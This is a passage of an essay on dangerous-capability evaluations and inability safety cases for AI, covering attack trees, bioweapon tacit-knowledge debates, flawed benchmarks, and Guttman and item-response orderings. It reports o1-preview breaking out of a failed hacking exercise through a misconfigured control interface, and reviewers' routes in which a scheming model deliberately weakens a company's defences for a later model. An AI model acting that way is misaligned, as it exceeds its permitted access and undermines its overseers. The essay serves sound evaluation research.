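Other companies could use the list too. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products, with DeepMind's case as one part of the argument. They conclude that customers would benefit from such cases but that developers don't currently supply them. They also warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody understands the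 argument. They would therefore ask decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the decision, and to state which parts they don't understand and whether those parts matter.

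## Other routes to the same harm

To check that every workable attack includes a given step, evaluators need a way of laying out all the attacks together. Security engineers have one. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it on branches below. (Weiss proposed the first diagram of this sort, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods.)

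Schneier's example is a thief who wants to open a safe. The thief could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that he can open it later. Any one of these is enough, so an "or" joins them. An "and" joins steps that only work together. For example, to overhear the combination, the thief has to listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it.

Once someone has marked the lowest entries as possible or impossible, every entry above them can be marked using two rules. An "or" entry is impossible only if all its branches are impossible, and an "and" entry is impossible if any of its steps is.

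### A break-in with three ways in

Suppose the threat is that someone breaks into a water company's network and stops its pumps. A small tree might look like this:

- Stop the pumps, which takes all of these steps:
  - Get into the network, in any one of these ways:
    - find a new software flaw and exploit it
    - exploit a known flaw that the company has not repaired
    - steal an employee's password and log in
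  - Reach the computer that controls the pumps
  - Make that computer stop them

The tree contains three complete routes, one for each way in. It has the same structure as a fault tree, which engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that analysts use fault trees to find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest sets of events that together cause the failure. Each route here is a minimal cut set for stopping the pumps.

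If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the routes, written as sets of steps, a skill is necessary only if it belongs to R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃. A model's failures rule out the attack if every route contains at least one step that the model failed. For an attacker who depends on the model for everything, the tree gives these results:

| What the model cannot do | Routes still open |
|---|---|
| Find new flaws | Known flaw, stolen password |
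| Exploit flaws of any kind | Stolen password |
| Exploit flaws of any kind, or steal passwords | None |
| Reach the control computer | None |

If a model can't find new flaws, that rules out only one of the three routes. All three require reaching the control computer, so a model that can't do that can't use any of them.

But there are many ways to "reach the control computer", and any one of them is enough. A test of one method shows only whether the model can use that method. And if the company has connected the control computer directly to the internet, an attacker can skip the step. Evaluators can make a step harder to avoid by describing it more generally, but that makes it harder to write a single test that every capable model would pass.

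Schneier also adds costs to his trees. An "or" node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an "and" node costs the sum of its steps. In his example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the thief switches to the next cheapest attack, which costs $60,000. Similarly, when a model fails on one branch, the attacker moves to another, which may cost only a little more.

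### Ways round a missing skill

An attacker can use a technique that doesn't require the tested skill. Schneier drew a tree of ways to read messages encrypted with PGP, an email security program. PGP's users worried about how long its encryption keys should be, but a spy could read the messages without breaking the encryption, by filming the screen or recording what the victim typed. Schneier compares lengthening the key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. An evaluator who reports that a model can't break the encryption has tested only one way of reading the messages.

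A human partner can also supply the skill the model lacks. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage from a guide to building secure servers, notes that the costs in its attack tree assume an attacker who must hire people for each task, and that they might be very different for a skilled attacker. In the water company example, a disgruntled employee is already inside the network and needs the model only for the rest of the attack.

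An attacker can also buy what the model can't provide. Criminals sell stolen passwords, and a model that does badly on a DNA-cloning benchmark might still help someone who pays a company to do the cloning. So even if every route to the harm includes a certain step, a model's failure at that step is weak evidence that it can't help cause the harm when the attacker can get the step done elsewhere.

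The hardest bypasses to foresee are methods that suit machines but not people. Suppose a job has five steps, and a model gets each one right one time in ten. It would complete the whole job in one run only once in 100,000 tries. But if many copies of the model pass their progress on to each other, they need about ten tries per step, or fifty in all. This works only if the copies can tell when a step has succeeded and a failed try doesn't spoil the earlier work. Those conditions often hold in programming, but less often in laboratory work.

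Running many copies of a model can also make a human skill unnecessary. Human hackers can't attack everyone, so they have to be good at choosing targets. An evaluator might test whether a model can pick a weakly defended company, but thousands of copies could try every company on a list. Barnett and Thiergart point out that skilled attackers may see little reason to work on getting more out of a system that is no better than they are, but that even a system below human level could be worth the effort if it made attacks possible on a new scale.

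### The dispute over laboratory skill

Hands-on skill in biology is the most disputed example of a supposedly unavoidable step. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people cannot easily put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) associates the idea in the natural sciences mainly with Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists rely on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods. If making a biological weapon always requires tacit knowledge, and a chatbot can't teach it, a novice with a chatbot will fail.

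This debate predates worries about chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* challenged the common claim that synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, was putting weapons within reach of amateurs. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the field's awkward position. If tacit knowledge still mattered, outsiders would struggle and there was less to fear. But if engineering removed the need for it, as the field's promoters hoped, the danger would grow.

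In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the barrier remains. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. One facility received detailed protocols and samples for a weapon that another institute had designed, but took five years to produce it. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them. The staff also had to adapt the protocols to their own equipment and conditions.

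She thinks no single person can hold all the knowledge required. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation works. A novice also can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong. A weapon takes several stages of work, each requiring its own skills, so help with one stage may achieve little.

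Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning biology to learning plumbing or surgery, where a beginner improves by failing repeatedly in front of someone experienced. Olvera's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists, but harmed nobody when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerated, because basic training is enough for most of the work, and that the cult had been freakishly incompetent.

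*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, makes the opposite case. It argues that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier. Brent and McKelvey divide this knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can give guidance on each in words. Their case study is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who used online sources to learn how to make a bomb. They claim that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a virology task and report that the models gave accurate guidance.

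One success in chemistry is weak evidence about biology, and it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. The conversations with the models show what the models can write, but not what a novice can do with it. But the Soviet case is also weaker evidence than it first looks. Written protocols were not enough, but people who had the skill could pass it on. The staff at the facility also couldn't ask a document questions, whereas a chatbot can answer them. Trials with people can measure whether novices can use the answers.

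The two sides also define tacit knowledge differently. Under the RAND paper's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to definitions that reduce tacit knowledge to tips that can be put into words. The definition matters for testing because OpenAI has tested "tacit knowledge" with multiple-choice questions. No model beat the experts' consensus score of 80% on them, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* similarly relies on a benchmark in which models outperformed most virologists at troubleshooting practical work. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a written test can't measure the part of the skill that can't be put into words, so neither a pass nor a fail shows whether a novice could acquire it.

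Suppose she is right, and no text can teach the skill. The barrier then keeps out novices who have only a chatbot, but not people who already work in a laboratory or who can hire or persuade someone who does. Many people have had months of laboratory training. The knowledge these attackers lack may be the kind that a model can put into words, and a model's low score on practical skill is no evidence that it can't supply that knowledge. A developer who relies on the low score has to argue that attackers have no other source of the skill, a claim about people that no test of the model can support.

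Automation could remove the barrier for novices too. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, such systems need experts to set them up for each new job. Paying a company to do part of the work would still leave other parts that no legitimate company would do.

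### Testing what attacks have in common

An obvious remedy is to test the steps that many attacks share. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 cases of people using AI in cyber attacks and condensed them into seven typical attacks. They then used incident records and experts' cost estimates to look for the stages that are hardest or most expensive for attackers. They found that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect other stages, such as gathering information about the target, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network.

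Some of the neglected stages would make better rule-out tests than exploitation. An intruder with a stolen password doesn't have to exploit a flaw, but may still have to stay hidden. However, a bottleneck is a stage that takes a lot of resources, and an attacker may be able to avoid it altogether. Rodriguez and colleagues also favoured common attacks, which suits their purpose of helping defenders decide what to protect first. But one rare route that the model makes possible is enough to defeat an inability argument.

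Conversely, a step can be necessary without being a bottleneck. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, responds to critics who say that the "true" obstacle to a biological weapon is getting materials and equipment. It replies partly that outsourcing and laboratory automation may remove that obstacle. If the critics are right, the obstacle is a good reason not to panic when a model scores well. But however hard the materials were to get, a low score would still rule out the weapon if every route required the knowledge and the attacker could get it only from the model.

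If the routes have no testable step in common, evaluators can test each route separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* analyzes attacks at this level of detail, with a separate probability of success for each relevant tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. But with more tests, a harmless model is more likely to pass at least one. If 60% of harmless models fail each of three independent tests, only about 22% fail all three.

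Evaluators can't test a route that is missing from the tree. Goemans and colleagues deal with this by dividing cyber attacks into conventional ones, which developers can list and test, and novel ones, which they can't. The two groups cover every attack by definition. The developer watches for novel attacks after release, revises the safety case when it finds one, and takes the system offline in an emergency.

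Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm might come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This part of the case also relies on monitoring and an off switch, so it is no longer an inability argument.

### Starting with the easiest attacks

The template from Goemans and colleagues also limits the list by starting with the easiest risk models. This works when each harder attack is an easier one with obstacles added.

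Testing only the easiest attack fails when the attacks require different skills. Talking an employee into giving away a password may require less expertise than finding a new flaw in the company's software. But a model trained mainly on code might be bad at the conversation and good at finding the flaw. If evaluators tested only the conversation because people find it easier, they would wrongly judge the model safe. They should instead group the attacks by the skills they use and test the easiest one in each group.

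Developers also have to know which attacks exist. Governments keep some methods secret for national security, as Goemans and colleagues point out, so the easiest attack might not be on a developer's list. They suggest working with national cyber security authorities, but still regard uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete as perhaps the central difficulty for safety cases of this kind.

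### How good the red team has to be

All these remedies depend on the skill of the people who draw the tree. The fifth claim in the inability argument from Clymer and colleagues is that the red team is good enough at this. To defend that claim, the developer has to say who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Barnett and Thiergart set a higher standard, requiring evaluators to find every route an attacker could use. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at this but might not match states.

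Clymer and colleagues list some advantages a red team has when it tests safeguards, including private knowledge of how the safeguards work. That knowledge doesn't help in an inability argument, which assumes there are no safeguards. Attackers may also have the red team's other advantages, such as help from AI.

Schneier advises giving the finished tree to someone else to add whatever they can think of, and repeating this, possibly for months. Evaluators could also use the second person's work to estimate how much is still missing, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team lists 12 routes and a second team, working separately, lists 10, including 8 of the first team's. The second team found two thirds of the first team's routes. If its 10 routes are also two thirds of all routes, there are about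 15, and the teams have found 14 between them. The true number is probably higher, because two teams with similar training will overlook the same obscure routes.

A second team can find kinds of routes that the first team left out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out their own routes to harm and compare them with the developer's. Its reviewers did so and described some routes that involve two models. The first model weakens the company's defences, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakened defences. The later model might then need less stealth than DeepMind's argument assumes, and a test of that model alone would not reveal this.

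An AI system might also think of a strategy that no red team has considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest developers could argue against this by testing how well the system plans. This argument is reasonable for a model as weak as GPT-2, which would probably fail on an unlisted route for the same reasons it fails on the listed ones. Developers can't make the argument for a model that plans well, even if the model fails a test on every route the red team listed.

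## Difficulty that the proxy has and the threat does not

Even if a red team lists every route to a harm and evaluators test a step that all the routes share, a dangerous model can still fail because of extraneous difficulty in the test. Evaluators rarely add this difficulty on purpose. To make a test safe, cheap and easy for a computer to mark, they leave out the human partner, accept only one short answer or cut off the internet. An attacker doesn't have to work under any of these restrictions. A proxy that looks like a small part of the threat task can therefore be harder for some models than the whole task.

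### Leaving out the person

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a trial where biology experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned each person to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing. It published the pass rates only as a chart. One outside reader estimated from the chart that novices scored about 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. A forum post, also called *GPT-4o system card*, says that the model clearly helped people, although OpenAI didn't say so in words.

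A month later, OpenAI's *o1 system card* included a chart of how well models, working alone, answered long written questions about the same stages of making a threat. GPT-4o's bars have no numbers but appear to be at about 0%. An evaluator who saw only that chart might have concluded that GPT-4o couldn't help a novice with such questions.

However, the two tests may have differed. OpenAI adjusted the marking scheme for the later one and used o1-preview as the marker, so stricter marking might explain the zero. Another result in the same card also makes it hard to interpret the zero as inability. Biologists compared GPT-4o's answers with human experts' answers, which OpenAI had picked from the experts' three best, and judged GPT-4o's more accurate 51.5% of the time.

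A person can improve a model's answers by splitting up a question, noticing a gap in the answer and asking again, but can also make them worse. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices several 2025 models to use on eight sets of biology tasks. These novices were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, but the models often did better still when they worked alone. Evaluators can't know in advance whether a model will score higher alone or with a person, so for a rule-out test they should try both and use the higher score.

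### Leaving out the tools

GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to a perfect score on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test in 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, attribute the low score to how Meta ran the test. Meta showed the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would exploit it. The model had to reply in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning, and couldn't run the program to see whether its input worked. Human security researchers form a guess, test it and try again. Project Zero's Naptime software let models do the same by giving them a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts.

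Glazunov and Brand also reran the original test with extra attempts, which lets readers separate the effect of the attempts from the effect of the tools. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tasks.

| Model | 1 attempt, no tools | 20 attempts, no tools | 1 attempt, tools | 20 attempts, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
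| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

More attempts alone would not have shown what GPT-4 Turbo could do. The test gives half marks for an input of roughly the right length, and without tools, the model succeeded only in this partial way. Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

Meta's prompt left out the fact that the model had to exploit a flaw, which any attacker would have included. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with tools rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

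Meta concluded from low scores that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* accepts that the model wasn't dangerous but calls Meta's reasoning totally wrong. Meta was lucky that the models were also weak for other reasons.

### One attempt and a small budget

The same post reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. DeepMind later allowed for several attempts, which raised the score to about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the later figure as 0.73.

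The test, called RE-Bench, consists of machine learning problems that take a skilled person several hours. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a poor example solution, and 1 means it matched a good human one. For the higher score, DeepMind allowed the model a total of 32 hours per problem, which it could split into, for example, 16 two-hour runs, keeping the best result.

Counting only a model's best run can raise its score substantially without any change in the model. Suppose a model scores 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.10, but the best of 16 runs will be a 1 about 81% of the time. Using the best run is a fair way to score a threat only if the attacker can tell which run was best. On one problem, DeepMind used the average instead, because the model couldn't see its own score and so couldn't have picked its best run.

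DeepMind still placed the model below its alert threshold. It had set that threshold above human performance because it expected short, self-contained problems to be especially easy for AI.

Limits on time and computing remain a problem in tests of much stronger models. In September 2026, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's published evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. They agreed that it probably couldn't, but questioned one of the automated tests, in which people and models design RNA sequences. Anthropic told the people to spend no more than two to three hours, and gave the model two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens.

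The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They priced a million tokens at $50, based on a closely related model, and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, which comes to $300 to $750 for two to three hours. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the GPU, but the threat is a well-funded team, which would not stop at $50 of tokens. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the token limit, show how the score changes as the limit rises, or explain why the present limit is enough.

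### Faulty questions

A model can also fail because the question is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems graded by automated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which were 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

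OpenAI audited the problems that models tended to fail and found that most of them had a faulty test. Faults are probably less common among the other problems, but an argument that a model lacks a capability relies on the problems it failed.

Faulty questions account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 10 questions out of 100 are faulty and every model fails them. A weak model that also fails 45 of the sound questions has 55 failures, 18% of them on faulty questions. A strong model that fails only 5 of the sound questions has 15 failures, two thirds of them on faulty questions.

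Science tests also contain flawed questions. Only 74% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA had undisputed answers, and 57% of the virology questions in MMLU, a popular test, contained errors. A score of 70% on such a test might already match an expert's.

Sometimes a test is broken and can't be done as intended. During one of OpenAI's hacking exercises, the practice system that o1-preview was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the practice system that printed the flag, the secret text it had to retrieve. A model that could do the intended exercise but not find this workaround would have failed and been marked as unable to do the exercise.

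Faults can also make a test too easy. Glazunov and Brand noticed that in some of Meta's memory-corruption tasks, almost any unexpected character would crash the program. When they removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. A dangerous model can use a shortcut too, so shortcuts don't undermine a rule-out test, but they do let more harmless models pass.

### Refusals

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. An inability argument assumes that someone has removed every safeguard, so a refusal isn't evidence of inability.

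Evaluators have nevertheless recorded refusals as failures. When Zhang and colleagues measured how models did alone on a virology design task, they scored each refusal as zero. Yet 89.6% of the people in their study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards. The zeros may therefore understate what a patient user could get. (That comparison handicapped the models in another way as well. The novices received the paper describing the method that the task depends on, while the models had to find suitable papers themselves.)

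Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions and answers 70% of the others correctly. Its score is 42%, which would fall below a 50% pass mark even though the model could pass if it answered everything. Evaluators should report refusals separately and test a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI used such a version, the research version of GPT-4o, in its novice trial. In the o1 system card, OpenAI left the safety-trained models out of its overall comparison with experts because those models consistently refused at certain stages.

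### Questions trickier than the work

People who write tests for professionals often want questions that even professionals find difficult. The research organisation FutureHouse created Cloning Scenarios, a set of questions about copying and joining pieces of DNA, to find out whether models could assist biologists with new research. A question can take an expert up to an hour with specialised software. Experts get about 60% of the questions right, compared with 20% for guessing.

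In 2024 OpenAI used 33 of these questions as an early indicator of whether o1 could help with laboratory work. GPT-4o and three versions of o1 each answered 13 correctly (39.4%), and a fourth version of o1 answered 12. All of these scores were well below the experts'. But a model might fail these questions and still be a useful guide for a novice, because the DNA work needed for some viruses may be simpler than these puzzles, and some weapons require no cloning.

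The answer format can also make a proxy harder than the threat. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems in laboratory procedures, and its recommended format requires the model to pick out every correct statement from a list. If a model judges each of ten statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole list right only 35% of the time, but someone with a failed experiment may need just one good suggestion.

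An easier format may hide a real improvement between models, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show with the same test in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* When OpenAI asked for a single correct answer, o1 and o3 both scored 59%, but in the harder format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Both models may have reached the highest score the easier version could measure. The easier version is still the safer choice for ruling out a capability, though fewer models will fail it.

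### How to look for it

Evaluators can start by sorting the failed runs by cause, and should ask whether an attacker would face each cause too. In its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI lists several reasons why the model failed hacking exercises. It stuck with strategies that weren't working, missed the key idea, carried out good plans badly, or printed files so large that they filled its context window. An attacker could prevent the last problem with a few lines of code. METR reviewed the failures of agents built on o1-preview and found that only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model.

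Runs that failed for a reason the attacker wouldn't face are missing data. Suppose a model fails all 100 runs, 60 because it lacked the skill, 25 because it reached its token limit and 15 because it refused. Without the token limit and the refusals, it might have succeeded in any of the other 40, so the evaluators know only that its success rate in this sample would have been between 0% and 40%.

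Reading the runs shows only the obstacle that stopped the model, which may have failed at a later one too. Evaluators should therefore remove one obstacle at a time and retest, and then remove them all together. Giving Gemini 1.5 Flash either tools or 20 attempts raised its score by only 0.01, but giving it both raised the score to 0.26. An evaluator who tried only one change at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

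Evaluators also learn something when removing an obstacle doesn't change the score. The US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and found no clear effect on Cloning Scenarios, which suggests that missing software was not the main obstacle. Sometimes a change lowers the score. On the corrected memory-corruption tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 on its first attempt without Naptime's tools and 0.22 with them. Glazunov and Brand think that weaker models struggle to chain many tool calls. When a change lowers the score, evaluators should keep the higher one.

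Another check is to let people attempt the task under the model's constraints. If a security expert can't exploit a program after reading the code once, without notes or a chance to run it, the difficulty probably comes from the constraints. In the RNA task, $50 would buy 12 to 20 minutes of a scientist's time at the reviewers' rates, so Anthropic could test how far a scientist gets in 20 minutes. Even if people do well, the constraints could still hinder a model. A person who isn't allowed to write anything down can still think silently, but a model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning loses much of its ability to reason.

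Finally, evaluators can plot the score against the time allowed, which shows changes that a test at a single time limit would miss. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, 2025) compared human experts with the best AI agents of the time. Given two hours in total, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and given 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents.

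If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluators haven't found the model's limit. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 on the original memory-corruption tasks with 20 attempts of 16 steps each. With 40 attempts it reached 0.68, and with 20 attempts of 32 steps it reached 0.76.

A flat curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that more of this resource doesn't help. Without Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on the corrected tasks after both 10 and 20 attempts. With Naptime's tools it scored 0.55, so an evaluator who took 0.32 as its limit would have underestimated it.

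### Obstacles that only the attacker faces

A developer might object that this argument is one-sided, because real attacks also contain obstacles that tests leave out. Glazunov and Brand make this point about their own results. Each of Meta's tasks contains a flaw that the model can reach by typing an input, whereas much of real security research consists of working out where in a large system to look. Although they thought Meta's test was unrealistically hard, they also thought models needed to improve substantially before they could be of much use to security researchers.

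A threat task and its proxy can each have obstacles that the other lacks, and these don't cancel out. Obstacles found only in the threat task shrink T, the set of systems that can do that task, which makes it more likely that every system in T is also in P, the set that can pass the proxy. But obstacles found only in the proxy shrink P, and can exclude a system that is in T. If a model can overcome every obstacle in a real attack but fails the proxy because it has to answer in a strange format, it is a counterexample to the claim that failing the proxy shows a lack of the dangerous capability, however hard the attack is.

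Obstacles in the threat task can lower the miss rate. Suppose the proxy is a quiz that requires keeping track of many details. If the real attack is very demanding, any model able to carry it out can probably keep track of the quiz's details too. But a demanding threat doesn't help when the proxy's obstacle has nothing to do with ability. The software fault described earlier makes one test in ten fail regardless of the model's ability or the threat's difficulty.

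A harder threat is also a reason to start from a lower estimate of the chance that a model can carry it out, since fewer models will be able to. Developers can argue this, but they should do so separately, with evidence about the threat, because the argument doesn't make a bad test any better.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can look for extraneous difficulty only if developers describe their tests. Several of the 28 criteria in the first version of STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, would help. Under these criteria, developers should state the question format, how they checked the marking scheme, which safety measures were active, how they elicited the model's performance, how many runs they did and what happened under other conditions. If they compare the model with people, they should explain how the two tests differed.

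Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three because the reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

Seven of the criteria were not even partly met by any of the three reports. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A reader of those reports therefore could not have checked for most of the problems described here. The companies published all three before STREAM existed, so the low scores don't show that they ignored it. Even a report that fully complied with STREAM might not explain why the failed runs failed, because the standard's summary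 checklist has no item for this.

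## Checking the ordering against many models

By reading failed runs, evaluators can find out why one model failed a proxy. To find out whether models that fail it can still do harder things, they can give many models both the proxy and a harder task that is safe to run. The harder task takes the place of the threat task, and it could be a limit evaluation or something less ambitious. Suppose 20 models attempt both:

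| | Pass the proxy | Fail the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the harder task | 8 | 0 |
| Fail the harder task | 5 | 7 |

A model in the top right cell would be a counterexample, because it could do the harder task but failed the proxy. The cell is empty, so the ordering has held so far.

However, only 8 of the 20 models test the ordering, because a model that fails the harder task can't be a counterexample. If the miss rate for the harder task were 31%, eight capable models would all pass the proxy about 5% of the time. Evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most about 31%. When n capable models all pass the proxy, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

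This formula treats the models as independent, but models from one developer usually share data and training methods, and many published models are modified copies of the same original. If the eight models belong to three families whose members always pass or fail together, n is 3 and the bound is 63%.

Even with these bounds, a model that fails the proxy could still have the dangerous capability. Of the 12 models that fail the harder task, 7 (58%) also fail the proxy. Suppose an evaluator initially estimates a 10% chance that a new model can do the harder task. If the miss rate is 31%, a failure on the proxy lowers that estimate to 5.6%. If the miss rate is 63%, a failure raises it slightly, to 10.7%, because capable models then fail the proxy more often than incapable ones.

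An earlier example required a miss rate of at most 5.5%. To show that the rate is that low from a table like this one, evaluators would need 53 independent models that can do the harder task, and all 53 would have to pass the proxy. There probably aren't 53 independent families of strong models, so evaluators still need arguments about steps and routes.

One exception raises the bound more than one more success lowers it. If one of the eight capable models fails the proxy, the bound rises from 31% to 47%. The evaluators might rerun the test and find that a software fault caused the failure, but they can exclude the exception only if the fault can't recur when they test the new model.

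### Guttman scales

With more than two tasks, evaluators can look for a *prerequisite hierarchy*, an ordering in which no system passes a later task without being able to pass the earlier ones. Social scientists have long looked for such orderings in people's answers. In a *Guttman scale*, named after Louis Guttman, you can tell which tasks someone passed from how many they passed. If the tasks are addition, subtraction and multiplication, in that order, a child who passes two must have passed addition and subtraction. A child who can subtract and multiply but can't add violates the scale.

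Real answers rarely fit perfectly, so researchers calculate a *coefficient of reproducibility*:

1 − (errors / total responses).

An error is a response that differs from what the model's number of passes predicts. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) discusses the convention that Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility should be at least 0.90.

That standard is far too lax for an inability argument. Suppose 20 models attempt five tasks, and the proxy is the second easiest. Eight models pass the hardest task, but four of them fail the proxy while passing everything else. The other 16 models fit the scale perfectly. A model with four passes should have passed the four easiest tasks, so each exception produces two errors, a failure on the proxy and a pass on the hardest task. With 8 errors in 100 responses, the coefficient is 0.92. The scale therefore meets the standard even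 though half the models that can do the hardest task fail the proxy.

The coefficient also depends on how widely the test-takers vary in ability. In Linacre's simulations, it reached 0.90 only when ability varied widely, while the number of people and the number of tasks made almost no difference. Evaluators could therefore raise the coefficient by adding a few very old, weak models, even though these provide no information about the miss rate.

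Chance alone can also produce an ordering with no exceptions. *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) describes two ways of estimating the reproducibility expected by chance, one of which treats the tasks as unrelated. That assumption can also be applied to the table of 20 models, where 13 pass the proxy. If the two tasks were unrelated, all eight capable models would be among those 13 only about 1% of the time. But if 19 of the 20 models had passed the proxy, all eight would be among them 60% of the time by chance.

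A second measure, the *coefficient of scalability*, partly corrects for this by comparing the number of errors with the number expected by chance, or with the largest number possible. Linacre shows that these two versions give very different values, and he concludes that Guttman's coefficients are of little use for judging data quality. For a rule-out test, evaluators should report the number of models in the top right cell and the bound on the miss rate.

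Coefficients for single questions may be more useful, because an exception to the ordering can come from a bad question. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses new coefficients of this kind to find faulty questions in popular benchmarks. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, its answer key may be wrong.

### Prerequisites that have alternatives

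A Guttman scale puts all tasks in a single order. *Knowledge space theory* also covers tasks that can't be ordered this way. Doignon and Falmagne developed it to assess students and summarise it in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015). A student's *knowledge state* is the set of problem types she has mastered, and the theory starts from a list of all the states that can occur. One problem type is a prerequisite for another if every state that contains the second also contains the first. This is the relation T ⊆ P again, with knowledge states in place of AI systems.

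The theory also covers prerequisites that have alternatives. In an example with ten types of algebra problem, there are two smallest states in which a student can graph a line from its equation. Both include plotting a point. One also includes graphing integer functions, while the other instead includes multiplying binomials and dividing expressions with exponents. Only plotting a point would work as a rule-out test, because a student who can't graph integer functions, for example, might still be able to graph a line.

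A student who graphs lines correctly but fails at plotting points doesn't match any state on the list. She may have made a careless mistake in plotting the points or guessed the graphing answer, and the theory allows for both. If many students give the same pattern of answers, the list is probably wrong.

A teaching system called ALEKS uses the theory with millions of students. It can assess a student on a beginning algebra course of up to 650 problem types with 25 to 35 questions, because each answer is evidence about related problem types. Students succeed about 93% of the time when they try to learn a type they are ready for according to the theory, which is good evidence that the orderings work for students. But language models learn from different material and in a different order, so evaluators would have to rebuild the list of states from models' results.

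### Orderings with probabilities

*Item response theory* replaces strict orderings with probabilities. In a common version, a model with ability θ passes a task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the task's difficulty and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The *Rasch model* is a simpler version in which a is the same for every task.

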